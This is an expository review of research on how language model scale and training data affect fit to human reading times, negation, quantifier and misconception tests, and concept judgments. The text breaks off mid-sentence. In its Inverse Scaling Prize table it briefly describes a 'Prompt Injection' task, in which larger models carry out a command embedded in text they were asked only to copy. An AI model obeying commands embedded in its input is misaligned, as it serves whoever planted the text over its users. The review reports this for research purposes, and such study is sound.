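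The regression also estimates how many milliseconds to add per bit of surprisal, so halving every surprisal would leave the fit unchanged. A model's score falls only if its surprisals change proportionally more for some words than for others.

### Better models used to fit better

In the 2010s, models with lower perplexity also fitted reading times better. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) reviews this work. In a 2018 comparison by Adam Goodkind and Klinton Bicknell, fit improved linearly as perplexity fell, and two later comparisons mostly agreed. These models were small; some only counted short word sequences, and others were modest neural networks. *Lower Perplexity is Not Always Human-Like* (2021) reports an early exception, with the usual trend for English newspaper text but no consistent trend for Japanese.

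The English trend reversed in larger models. Oh and Schuler tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two datasets that most later studies also use. The Natural Stories Corpus has self-paced reading times from 181 people who read ten stories, and the Dundee Corpus has the eye movements of ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials. In every family and on both datasets, the smallest model predicted reading times best, and predictions got worse with each increase in model size. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance gets worse as models or their training data grow.

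These comparisons couldn't separate the effect of model size from that of training text. The OPT models were trained on about 180 billion tokens and the GPT-2 models on about 15 billion, yet OPT models predicted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size. The two corpora also differed in content, so this doesn't show that more text helped.

### The peak at two billion tokens

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, varied the amount of text within the same model by using saved checkpoints of eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight were trained on the same text in the same order. Most of them fit both datasets best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. At that point, size made no consistent difference. After the full 300 billion tokens, each larger model fit worse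 than the one below it in size, so the fit had declined most in the largest models.

The 2 billion figure is approximate. Pythia's nearest other checkpoints are at 512 and 2,000 steps, so the true peak could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 4.2 billion tokens.

The baseline regression also left out word frequency. Common words are both quick to read and easy to predict, so some of the effect attributed to surprisal may be due to frequency. Oh and Schuler left it out because any frequency estimate depends on the corpus used for counting, but they acknowledge that including it could move the peak. *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size* (Oh, Yue and Schuler, 2024) did include frequency, and the turning point was still at around 1,000 steps.

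A model can also be too small to predict reading times well. Oh and Schuler trained eight more models, the largest of which matched the smallest Pythia, on about 21 billion tokens each. The two largest fit reading times best at 1,000 steps and then got worse. Some of the smaller ones peaked at around 2,000 steps and then levelled off. By the end of training, the best fit came from a model with two layers and 192 numbers to represent each token. Smaller models fit worse, even though they had never become too good at predicting text.

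When Oh and Schuler plotted fit to reading times against perplexity, the points from models of different sizes formed one continuous curve. A large model early in training and a small one later in training therefore fit reading times about equally well if they have the same perplexity. Small models avoid most of the decline in fit because they never reach the low perplexities at which it happens.

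#### Is there anything special about two billion?

Two billion tokens is much more language than people typically experience. Even at 7 million words a year, the top of the range that the BabyLM organisers give for children, a person would hear only 350 million words in fifty years.

The peak can also come much earlier. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained small GPT-2-style models with various batch sizes and compared them with Pythia. They looked for when specialised attention heads appear. Attention heads are parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One specialised type, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Carver" has occurred before, it makes "Carver" more likely after the next "Mrs".

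These heads emerged at around 64 million tokens in some of the small models and 2 billion in Pythia. On three of the four reading datasets, the best fit came at about the same time as the heads. Changing the batch size moved the transition, so the number of updates matters as well as the amount of text.

The specialised heads are probably not the direct cause of the decline. When Aoyama and Wilcox switched them off one at a time, the results were mixed. A one-layer model can't form induction heads, yet its fit to human reading times also began to decline. But when they changed the training so that fewer specialised heads formed, the decline was smaller. Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards.

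### Rare words become too predictable

In Oh and Schuler's earlier comparison, the regressions based on the 17 models predicted that people would read nouns, adjectives and names much faster than they did, and these errors grew with model size. Oh and colleagues then tested whether word frequency could explain the pattern. They added the Pythia family and two more English datasets, one with 14 people reading an Agatha Christie novel and one with 84 people reading short passages. When they divided the words in each dataset into five groups by frequency, fit worsened most steeply with model size for the rarest fifth on all four datasets.

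An invented example shows how better predictions of rare words can spoil the fit. Here are four words, with the time readers spent on each and the surprisals from an early and a late checkpoint of the same model:

| Word | Reading time | Early surprisal | Late surprisal | Time predicted from late surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 200 ms | 1 bit | 1 bit | 192 ms |
| door | 230 ms | 4 bits | 4 bits | 242 ms |
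| lantern | 260 ms | 7 bits | 6 bits | 275 ms |
| sexton | 310 ms | 12 bits | 7 bits | 292 ms |

The early surprisals fit the reading times perfectly, at 190 milliseconds plus 10 per bit. The late checkpoint is better at predicting text, with an average surprisal of 4.5 bits instead of 6. If each word is one token, its perplexity is about 23 instead of 64. But "sexton" has become almost as predictable as "lantern", while readers still slow down for it. Fitting the late surprisals raises the rate to about 17 milliseconds per bit, but the regression still predicts too little time for "sexton" and now too much for "door" and "lantern". Oh and colleagues found both kinds of error in larger models, with predicted reading times too short for rare words and too long for more common ones.

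The Pythia checkpoints show when in training models start to predict reading times less well. For the first 256 steps, the models mainly learned to predict frequent tokens. They then improved on rarer ones, and until about step 1,000 this also improved their predictions of reading times. From step 2,000, the larger models began to predict rare words better than the smaller ones did. Word prediction kept improving, but the errors in predicted reading time grew, and they grew faster in larger models.

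The researchers next limited the trained models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. The surprisal of rare words rose in every model, and it rose most in the larger ones, so they had been using distant context more. Larger models also had stronger associations with nearby words, so their greater use of distant context wasn't their only advantage.

This evidence shows where models mispredict reading times, but not why readers fail to predict the words that models can. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that models now predict text much better than people do. They attribute this to the amount of training text and to models' better memory, both for what they learned in training and for the passage they are processing. On this view, the amount of text is only part of the problem, since a person who had read as much would still forget most of it.

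### Had the models already seen the test passages?

Much of the text in the reading datasets is available online, so it could have been in the training corpora. A model that had memorised a passage would give its words very low surprisals, and larger models memorise more. To test this explanation, Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched the Pythia training text and an open copy of GPT-2's for passages from five reading datasets. Only Provo, the dataset of short passages, had any passages that appeared in full in both corpora. Most of the Provo passages that overlapped heavily with the training text occurred fewer than ten times.

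They then selected about 21 billion tokens of training text that never shared more than 11 consecutive tokens with any reading passage, and trained models of 28, 70 and 162 million parameters on it. The larger models still predicted reading times less well on all five datasets.

Finally, they trained the models for a few more steps on the reading passages themselves to simulate leakage. This lowered the fit to reading times, especially for the larger models. Leakage can therefore exaggerate inverse scaling, but inverse scaling also occurs without it. The search for leaked passages could have missed paraphrases, and the new models were small. The experiment also compared models of different sizes and didn't track how fit peaks and then declines during training. However, larger models and models trained for longer make errors on the same rare words, so leakage is an unlikely cause of that decline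 too.

### Do readers' eyes follow short word sequences?

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer another explanation based on reading speed. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word during the first pass, and the eye muscles need some of that time to prepare the next movement. They argue that the brain often can't have worked out the full meaning of the preceding text by then. The predictions that guide the eyes may therefore depend on simpler patterns, such as which word tends to follow which.

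They call this the *n*-gram hypothesis. An *n*-gram is a sequence of *n* words, so "front door" is a bigram and "the front door" is a trigram. A bigram model estimates the probability of "door" from how often it follows "front". It ignores everything earlier, so it predicts rare words poorly even when the wider passage makes them likely.

In a first experiment, researchers counted word sequences in six text corpora, the largest with trillions of tokens, and compared the resulting surprisals with eye movements in the Provo corpus. Single-word frequencies and bigrams matched reading times best, and the match improved slightly with larger corpora. Trigrams and longer sequences matched less well, and larger corpora tended to worsen the match. So more text makes a model worse at predicting reading times only when it lets the model learn statistics more complex than word frequencies and bigrams.

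Michaelov and Levy then followed three families of neural models through training, using both Provo and the Christie novel. For each checkpoint, they calculated how closely the model's surprisals followed bigram surprisals and how closely those same surprisals followed gaze durations. Across checkpoints, these two measures correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. In Pythia, both peaked at around 1,000 training steps.

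These high correlations don't establish causation, because any two quantities that rise and then fall at the same points in training will be highly correlated. At their best, the neural models also predicted reading times slightly better than the raw *n*-gram counts did. This may be because the models estimate rare sequences more smoothly, or because readers respond to something the counts leave out, such as whether a word is related to the topic.

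Results on context give the hypothesis mixed support. Michaelov and Levy list several studies in which models fitted reading times better when their context or memory was limited. By contrast, *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (2026) reports that giving GPT-2 models more context generally improved the fit, although very short contexts also showed some advantage. On OneStop, a newer eye-tracking dataset with 360 readers, the medium-sized GPT-2 also fitted consistently better than the small one, against the usual trend.

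### Are researchers reading out the wrong layer?

A model's prediction normally comes from its last layer. The logit lens produces one from an inner layer by feeding that layer's numbers directly into the output step. Applying it to every layer gives each word a surprisal at each layer.

*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 21 models with 14 million to 66 billion parameters and 15 sets of human measurements. For eye tracking and self-paced reading, inner layers usually fitted the measurements better than the last layer. On the self-paced reading times from Natural Stories, the average gain in log-likelihood was more than three times as large in the first fifth of the layers as in the last fifth.

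At their best layers, larger models generally predicted reading times at least as well as smaller ones. The larger models therefore still contain the information needed to predict reading times, even though their final predictions reflect it less.

Choosing the best layer gives large models an advantage, because they have more layers to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues checked what share of a model's inner layers beat the best last-layer score in the same family. The share was typically about 80% in models with at least a billion parameters, so a few layers scoring well by chance can't explain the result. It was much lower for some Pythia models on the Dundee eye-movement data, and zero for the Pythia model with a billion parameters.

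Results from the inner layers also support the *n*-gram account. Surprisals from earlier layers were closer to bigram surprisals, while those from later layers were closer to the predictions of the model with the lowest perplexity. Using an inner layer improved reading-time predictions most for long and infrequent words. A large model may first compute something like a bigram prediction and then use the wider context to make it more accurate than readers' own predictions.

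Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, used regression to predict reading times from the full list of numbers in each layer. In English, early layers predicted first fixations and gaze durations better than surprisal did. Surprisal remained better for total reading time, and in Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish it often matched or beat the layers. No layer or predictor was best for every language and measure.

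### Slower measures and brain scans

If the decline came only from the speed of eye movements, it should disappear for slower measures. It seems to disappear for one of them, the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for unexpected words. Michaelov and Levy cite a 2026 study by Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen in which better language models predicted the N400 better but did not predict reading times better.

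In the Maze task, people choose between two possible continuations at every word, which forces them to use more of the context. Later layers fitted their response times best, as we would expect from the timing account. But larger models still fitted the Maze times for Natural Stories less well than smaller models did, even when Kuribayashi and colleagues used the best layer.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain, raises a similar difficulty. Lin and Schuler (2025), in *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly*, tested surprisal from 17 models on two English datasets. In one, 78 people listened to the Natural Stories. The blood response to a word unfolds over several seconds, so the researchers spread each word's surprisal over that time to match the shape of the response. In the other,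 small groups read short passages, and the researchers used the surprisal of each sentence's last word to represent the whole sentence.

Larger models fitted significantly worse on both. The pattern was less regular than for reading times, and on the second dataset it was no longer significant when Lin and Schuler averaged the scans across people. The models differed in size and the researchers didn't follow them through training, so this result extends the effect of size, not the two-billion-token peak. But it suggests that hurried eye movements aren't the whole explanation. (Studies that predict brain activity from a model's internal numbers instead of its surprisal have found larger models better.)

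### The pattern depends on the text in Chinese

Most of this evidence is in English. Zhu, Xu and colleagues ran a comparable test in Mandarin in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (October 2026). They trained five models on the same 30 billion tokens of Chinese web text and saved 40 checkpoints of each. They compared the models' surprisals with the eye movements of people reading a detective novel, news reports and encyclopedia-style passages.

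The table shows the average gain in log-likelihood over the last 60% of training. The columns give the number of parameters. Gains can be compared within a row but not between texts, because the texts have different numbers of observations.

| Text | Measure | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel | First fixation | 194 | 458 | 579 | 661 | 676 |
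| Novel | Total time | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News | First fixation | 135 | 128 | 110 | 83 | 78 |
| News | Total time | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia | First fixation | 42 | 37 | 40 | 24 | 14 |
| Encyclopedia | Total time | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

On the novel, larger models fitted better on every measure, and further training barely reduced the fit. On the encyclopedia passages, the largest model's fit peaked after only about 170 million tokens and then fell by 76% to 85%, depending on the measure. On the news reports, the largest model lost 41% of its peak gain for first fixations and 24% for total reading time. Its fit to total reading time peaked at about 2.5 billion tokens, close to the English figure.

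These results limit the *n*-gram account, because they show that a model can become less like an *n*-gram model without fitting reading times much worse. The largest model's surprisals moved away from trigram surprisals by the same amount on the novel as on the news reports, but its fit to first fixations fell by only 1% on the novel. Zhu and colleagues took their *n*-gram counts from Wikipedia, which may represent the novel poorly, but this would not explain why the language models kept fitting the novel's reading times well.

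Genre is a possible explanation, since the novel was the only narrative text among the three Chinese datasets. But the fit of English models declined on both Natural Stories and the Christie novel, so narrative text doesn't always prevent the decline. The Chinese datasets also had different readers and procedures. They do rule out inverse scaling as a fixed property of models above a certain size or amount of training, because the same five models fitted one set of readers better as they grew and another set worse.

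### What the decline says about the models

Oh and Schuler measured perplexity on the same passages that people had read, and it kept falling after the fit to reading times had peaked. So the models were getting better at predicting the text while getting worse at predicting reading times. The decline in thematic-fit scores was harder to interpret, because accuracy on the training tasks had stopped improving by then.

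So the decline is not evidence that a model has lost knowledge of meaning. Predicting a rare noun from a distant clue often requires more knowledge of the subject, and a person who can't predict the noun may still understand it when they read it. When people have time to choose a word, larger models can match them better. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compared models' predictions with the words people supply to complete a sentence. Larger models' predictions were closer in meaning to people's answers and depended less on which words often occur together, although even the best models gave those answers too little probability.

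The decline does challenge a common assumption about how to model readers. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, argues that surprisal theory can't be wrong unless something independent of reading times fixes which language model to use. Any set of difficulties can be turned into probabilities. For example, if three possible next words have difficulties of 1, 2 and 3, dividing *e*⁻¹, *e*⁻² and *e*⁻³ by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With natural logarithms, each word's surprisal is then its difficulty minus the same constant, about 0.59, as the theory requires.

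Cotterell argues that for two decades researchers avoided this problem by assuming that the right model was the distribution that produced the training text. If so, the closer a model comes to that distribution, the better it should predict reading times. The decline in English contradicts this. An inner layer that predicts reading times well doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it matches the corpus less closely than the model's final output does. Cotterell acknowledges that the argument holds only if the largest models come close to the true distribution of the corpus, which is plausible but unproved.

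A defender could reply that readers do predict as well as they can, given limited memory and attention. Cotterell accepts this reply if researchers specify the limits in advance, because otherwise they could explain any misfit by adding another limit. One approach is to blur or delete earlier words the way memory experiments suggest people forget them, and models modified this way have fitted human reading times better. The underlying language model, often GPT-2, is still trained on ordinary web text.

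Buxó-Lugo and colleagues also object to treating models as interchangeable. They compared three models of similar size on sentence completions. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia were highly correlated (0.92), but the two models reached them differently. Pythia's predictions developed gradually from layer to layer, while GPT-2's changed sharply at the end. A good fit to human data therefore doesn't show that a model processes sentences as people do, any more than a poor fit shows that it fails to understand them.

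The decline may also depend on the training corpus. Cotterell notes that models trained on conversation instead of web text might keep getting better at predicting reading times as their language modeling improves. The BabyLM models are trained largely on such text, but on at most 100 million words, far fewer than the Pythia models had been trained on when their predictions began to get worse.

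## Can further training make a model worse at negation, quantifiers and facts?

Tests of negation, quantifiers and facts have right and wrong answers, unlike comparisons of how easily models and readers predict rare words. On some of these tests, models have made more mistakes as they grew or trained on more text. In most of those cases, the wrong answer is likely to appear in ordinary writing, so a model may choose it more often as it gets better at predicting text.

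### Three questions with tempting answers

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes NeQA, a test of 300 multiple-choice questions made by inserting "not" after "is" in existing questions, which reverses the correct answer. One question is whether a beagle is "not a type of" dog or pigeon. The correct answer is "pigeon", but "dog" is the word that usually goes with "beagle". Small models seemed unable to handle the format and scored about 50%, the same as guessing. Larger models linked beagles to dogs, ignored the "not", and did worse than guessing.

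In a 2022 study of quantifiers, James Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen gave models phrases such as "Few postmen carry" and compared the probabilities of "mail" and "oil". They counted a model as correct if it preferred the typical word, "mail", after "most" and the atypical word, "oil", after "few". Larger models did better on "most" and worse on "few".

*Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) reanalysed the same probabilities for 960 sentences and models of up to 175 billion parameters. The curves looked almost identical without the quantifier, so the original score mainly measured how strongly a model associates postmen with mail. "Oil" is also one of countless things that few postmen carry, so even a model that understands "few" perfectly might give it a low probability.

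Gupta's own test keeps the noun and changes the quantifier, so "mail" should be less likely after "Few postmen carry" than after "Most postmen carry". Larger models did better on this, but the best scored only about 61%, against 50% by chance. In another comparison, Gupta added a quantifier to a phrase that had none. Larger models adjusted better for "few" but worse for "most", which Gupta calls inverse scaling. That decline is doubtful too, because "Postmen carry mail" already describes what postmen generally do, so adding "most" should not make "mail" much more likely.

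These results therefore don't establish that larger models understand quantifiers less well. They also compare models of different sizes, not models trained on different amounts of text. Nobody seems to have repeated the tests on models from 2025 and 2026.

Popular misconceptions are a different problem, because the training text often contains the wrong answer. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror. The GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters replied only that you smash a mirror, and the one with 6.7 billion said that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest, with 175 billion, said that you would have seven years of bad luck.

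Lin and colleagues call such an answer an imitative falsehood, a false statement that the training text makes likely. In most of the model families they tested, the largest models were the least truthful. The largest GPT-3 scored best, at 58%, when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. A person with internet access scored 94%.

The scoring exaggerated the decline because any answer that avoided a false statement counted as truthful, even a useless one. The researchers also selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which lowered that model's score in particular. But larger models also did worse in other model families and on a multiple-choice version, where a vague reply wasn't possible. They did better on ordinary trivia questions worded in the same way, so the question format doesn't explain the trend.

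### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest to find more tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants checked their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then tested them on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out tasks that exploited a quirk of one model family. The organisers received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes but no higher ones, partly because no entry demonstrated serious enough real-world consequences. In samples from each task, people agreed with the answer key at least 98% of the time.

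The table groups the winners by the cause that McKenzie and colleagues propose:

| Proposed cause | Task | Correct response | Tempting response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction | Copy a sentence with its typing error | Fix the error |
| | Memo Trap | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy", as instructed | "Fonder" |
| | Redefine | Treat π as 462 and give its first digit as 4 | 3 |
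| | Prompt Injection | Copy a sentence that contains a command | Carry out the command |
| Imitation of human errors | Modus Tollens | Accept that John has no pet, if any pet of his would be a dog and he has no dog | Reject the conclusion |
| An easier task gets in the way | Pattern Match Suppression | End the series A, B, A, B, A unexpectedly, with A | B |
| | NeQA | Answer the negated question | Ignore "not" |
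| | Sig Figs | Round to two significant figures | Round to two decimal places |
| | Into the Unknown | Pick the new fact that helps explain a choice | Pick a fact already given |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds | Judge it by its outcome |
| | Repetitive Algebra | Solve the equation | Copy the most recent answer |

The categories overlap, and some of the curves have simpler explanations. In Modus Tollens, for example, the correct answer to every item is "Yes", so a model that merely develops a preference for "No" will fall from 100% to zero, regardless of any change in its reasoning. Many models did score close to 0% or 100%.

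The main charts also can't separate the effect of training text from that of model size, because they plot scores against total training computation, which grows with both.

### Following the same models through training

McKenzie and colleagues tested a family of Anthropic models at 15 checkpoints between 34 million and 400 billion training tokens to isolate the effect of training. Scores on Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression fell during training at every model size. Scores on Sig Figs and Into the Unknown fell only in larger models.

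The clearest break was on Pattern Match Suppression, where accuracy dropped sharply at around one billion tokens in every model except the smallest, which dropped later. On Resisting Correction, however, most models improved suddenly at about the same point.

Both changes may come from the model learning to copy. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, emerged in Pythia at around 2 billion tokens. A model that has just learned to continue patterns would get better at repeating a sentence exactly and worse at breaking off a series of As and Bs. McKenzie and colleagues mention induction heads as a reason for including the pattern task, but they didn't check whether the heads formed at the same time as the scores changed.

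On four other tasks, including Memo Trap and Redefine, large models first improved and then got worse, so a study that stopped early would have shown only the improvement.

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, ran a similar analysis on the eight Pythia models. They tested each model at eight points in training, between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens, on the ten multiple-choice prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. For each task, they fitted a regression to estimate the effects of model size, the amount of training text and the combination of the two.

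Scores on five of the twelve tests fell both with model size and with the amount of training text: the two versions of TruthfulQA, Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. On all five, larger models also declined faster as training went on, as they did in predicting reading times. Scores on the other seven tests did not fall significantly with either size or text.

The other seven tasks gave weaker or mixed results. Scores on Resisting Correction improved overall, but the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best, got worse late in training. That model also declined on Repetitive Algebra, and the two largest models declined on Redefine. NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown and Modus Tollens showed no clear pattern.

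The NeQA result is a reason not to treat it as settled that more training text makes models worse at negation. McKenzie and colleagues describe the Anthropic curves as declining at every model size, while Michaelov and Bergen see a decline in the same curves only for the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With 300 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of almost 6 points either way, so small changes are easy to misread.

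The evidence for the other five is stronger, though not quite as strong as the regressions suggest, because they treat the 64 scores on each test as independent when checkpoints from one run share most of their training. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tests that already showed inverse scaling with model size, so we can't use five out of twelve to estimate how common such declines are.

### Some of the curves turn upward

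Tests on larger models soon challenged the prize results. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the eleven prize tasks. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six were U-shaped, meaning that scores fell and then rose as the models got larger, and scores on Repetitive Algebra improved throughout.

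The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the ten tasks scored by accuracy. The last column shows the largest model's score when the prompt included one worked example and the model reasoned before answering.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | 540 billion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 89.0 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | 82.5 |
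| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | 100.0 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | 32.5 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | 97.1 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | 98.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | 64.5 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 52.2 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 83.4 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | 71.4 |

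Even where results followed a U-shape, the largest model could still score below chance and below the smallest model, as it did on NeQA and Memo Trap. McKenzie and colleagues report that GPT-4 did very well on Modus Tollens, Into the Unknown and Repetitive Algebra, but scored below chance on Memo Trap.

The upturn also came from larger models rather than more text. The smallest PaLM model was trained on 40 billion tokens, and the three larger ones on 780 billion each. So the first step in each row mixes the effects of size and text, while the last step, where most of the recovery happens, changes only size.

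Wei and colleagues suggest that each prize task contains an easier "distractor" task, whose answer is wrong for the real task. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models learn the distractor and so do worse than guessing, and large models learn to ignore it.

A simple formula shows how this would work on NeQA. Suppose a model can handle the format and knows the underlying fact on a share *k* of the items, and takes account of "not" on a share *n* of those. If it guesses on the remaining 1 − *k*, its expected score is (1 − *k*)/2 + *kn*. A model with *k* = 0 scores 50%. If *k* rises to 0.9 while *n* is 0.1, the score falls to 14%, and if both reach 0.95, it rises to 93%. Learning more facts lowers the score as long as *n* stays below one half.

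On this account, the model has learned one of the two things the task requires before the other, rather than forgotten anything. Wei and colleagues call the idea speculative and didn't test it, but the effect of prompting fits it. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the scaling curves for all four remaining inverse tasks flat or U-shaped. With written reasoning as well, the largest model's NeQA score rose from 40% to 89%, although its training hadn't changed. Sig Figs scores, however, fell with written reasoning.

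The distractor account is less convincing for TruthfulQA. A model that predicts web text perfectly should sometimes repeat superstitions, because people write them down, and there is no reason to expect further pretraining on the same text to change that.

### Base models in 2025 and 2026

Base models, which are pretrained but not post-trained, still have trouble with negation. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. They used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "not" added, and checked whether each model scored a right continuation above a wrong one. The models did so on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones.

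The models did respond to "not", however. Adding it moved the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs, but not always far enough to correct the answer. For example, a model might make "frog" 50 times as likely as "mammal" without "not" and three times as likely with it, so it still gives the wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues traced much of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated one. When they stopped those layers from bringing in information from earlier words, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%, so the models already contained the information needed to answer more of the prompts correctly.

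The researchers also followed OLMo 2 through pretraining. Its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early on, then recovered with more text, as the distractor account would predict. But the recovery levelled off close to chance, and the finished model scored 54%.

Some scores keep rising and falling during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of two recent open model families, OLMo 3 and Apertus, on tasks much like those of the prize. In one task, the prompt contains three sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

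Scores swung in a similar way when the models had to tell what is true from what sounds true. For instance, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, though that sounds false. The same checkpoints scored steadily on ordinary benchmarks. Wen and colleagues suspect that simple solutions compete with general ones for limited room in the model, and that which kind prevails depends on the most recent training text. Larger models did better on easy versions of the tasks, but their scores showed the same swings on harder ones.

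These swings make it risky to infer a decline from a few checkpoints of one model. They are unlikely to explain the Pythia results, which come from eight models and show a trend across many checkpoints. But they could easily produce a single late drop like the one on Resisting Correction.

Base models have improved on questions about common misconceptions. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, report that scores now seem to rise as base models grow, so the trend of 2021 no longer holds. They are less sure about the original version, in which models write their own answers. Base models still score well below chat models that match them on general tests of knowledge and mathematics.

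### What post-training repairs

That gap suggests that much of the improvement on TruthfulQA comes from post-training. Unlike pretraining, it can reward a true answer over a popular one. Evans and colleagues judged that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the strongest model in their comparison, was probably close to human performance on a new version of the test with two options per question.

High scores on the multiple-choice versions call for some caution, because the true answers look different from the false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a few simple rules could reach 79.6% on the original version without access to the questions. For the two-option version, *Judging by the cover* (2026) describes a classifier that picks the true answer 68.9% of the time using only six features, such as an answer's length and whether it opens with a negation. A quarter of the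 true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

After the researchers removed the pairs that most favoured this shortcut, 476 of 790 remained and the classifier's score fell to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 open models hardly changed between the two versions (Spearman correlation 0.915). The flaw therefore gives more reason to doubt the models' scores than their ranking.

Post-training has helped less with negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reviews a 2023 study in which larger models were no better at negation, or were worse, and only instruction tuning eased the problem. It also cites a 2026 audit of ethical decisions in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the wording contained a simple negation.

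The failure also persists in recent commercial models. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight post-trained models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" After answering the first question correctly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer to the second 52% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so about 40% of the time. Among the open models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

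In some of these repeats, a model trained to be helpful may have understood the "not" but treated it as a mistake, because people rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain. But that wouldn't explain why models also failed on logic puzzles and questions about pictures, or why they repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. Models also tended to give the same answer to negated questions of the same type. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that isn't the capital is especially likely to be wrong when the question is about France.

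Yoon and colleagues tested only one model family, Gemma 3, at several sizes. Its repeat rate improved with size, falling from 61% at 4 billion parameters to 53% at 12 billion and 37% at 27 billion, which is ordinary rather than inverse scaling.

Targeted training helped more. Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to move further away from its original answer when a question contained a negation, especially if it had been confident. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on new questions of the kind used in training, and from 47% to 85% on the five other question sets. The model's scores on general tests barely changed.

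## Do larger models judge concepts more as people do?

Psychologists study concepts by asking people which of two things is more like a third. Researchers compare language models with people on this task, as they do on word-pair ratings and reading times. Larger models tend to answer more as people do, but some of the gain comes from being better at answering the question, and some kinds of meaning show no clear gain.

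### From triplets to a map of concepts

In a triplet question, a person compares three items, such as a lion, a crow and a banjo. They might pick the odd one out, or decide whether the lion is more like the crow or the banjo. The answer is a choice rather than a rating, so it doesn't matter if people use rating scales differently.

One large collection of human answers uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. In an online experiment, 12,340 people picked the odd one out of three objects, giving 4.7 million answers. The objects form about a billion possible triplets, so researchers use these answers to estimate a map that predicts the rest.

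The map gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For objects 1, 2 and 3, the probability that people treat 1 and 2 as the closest pair, and so reject 3, is

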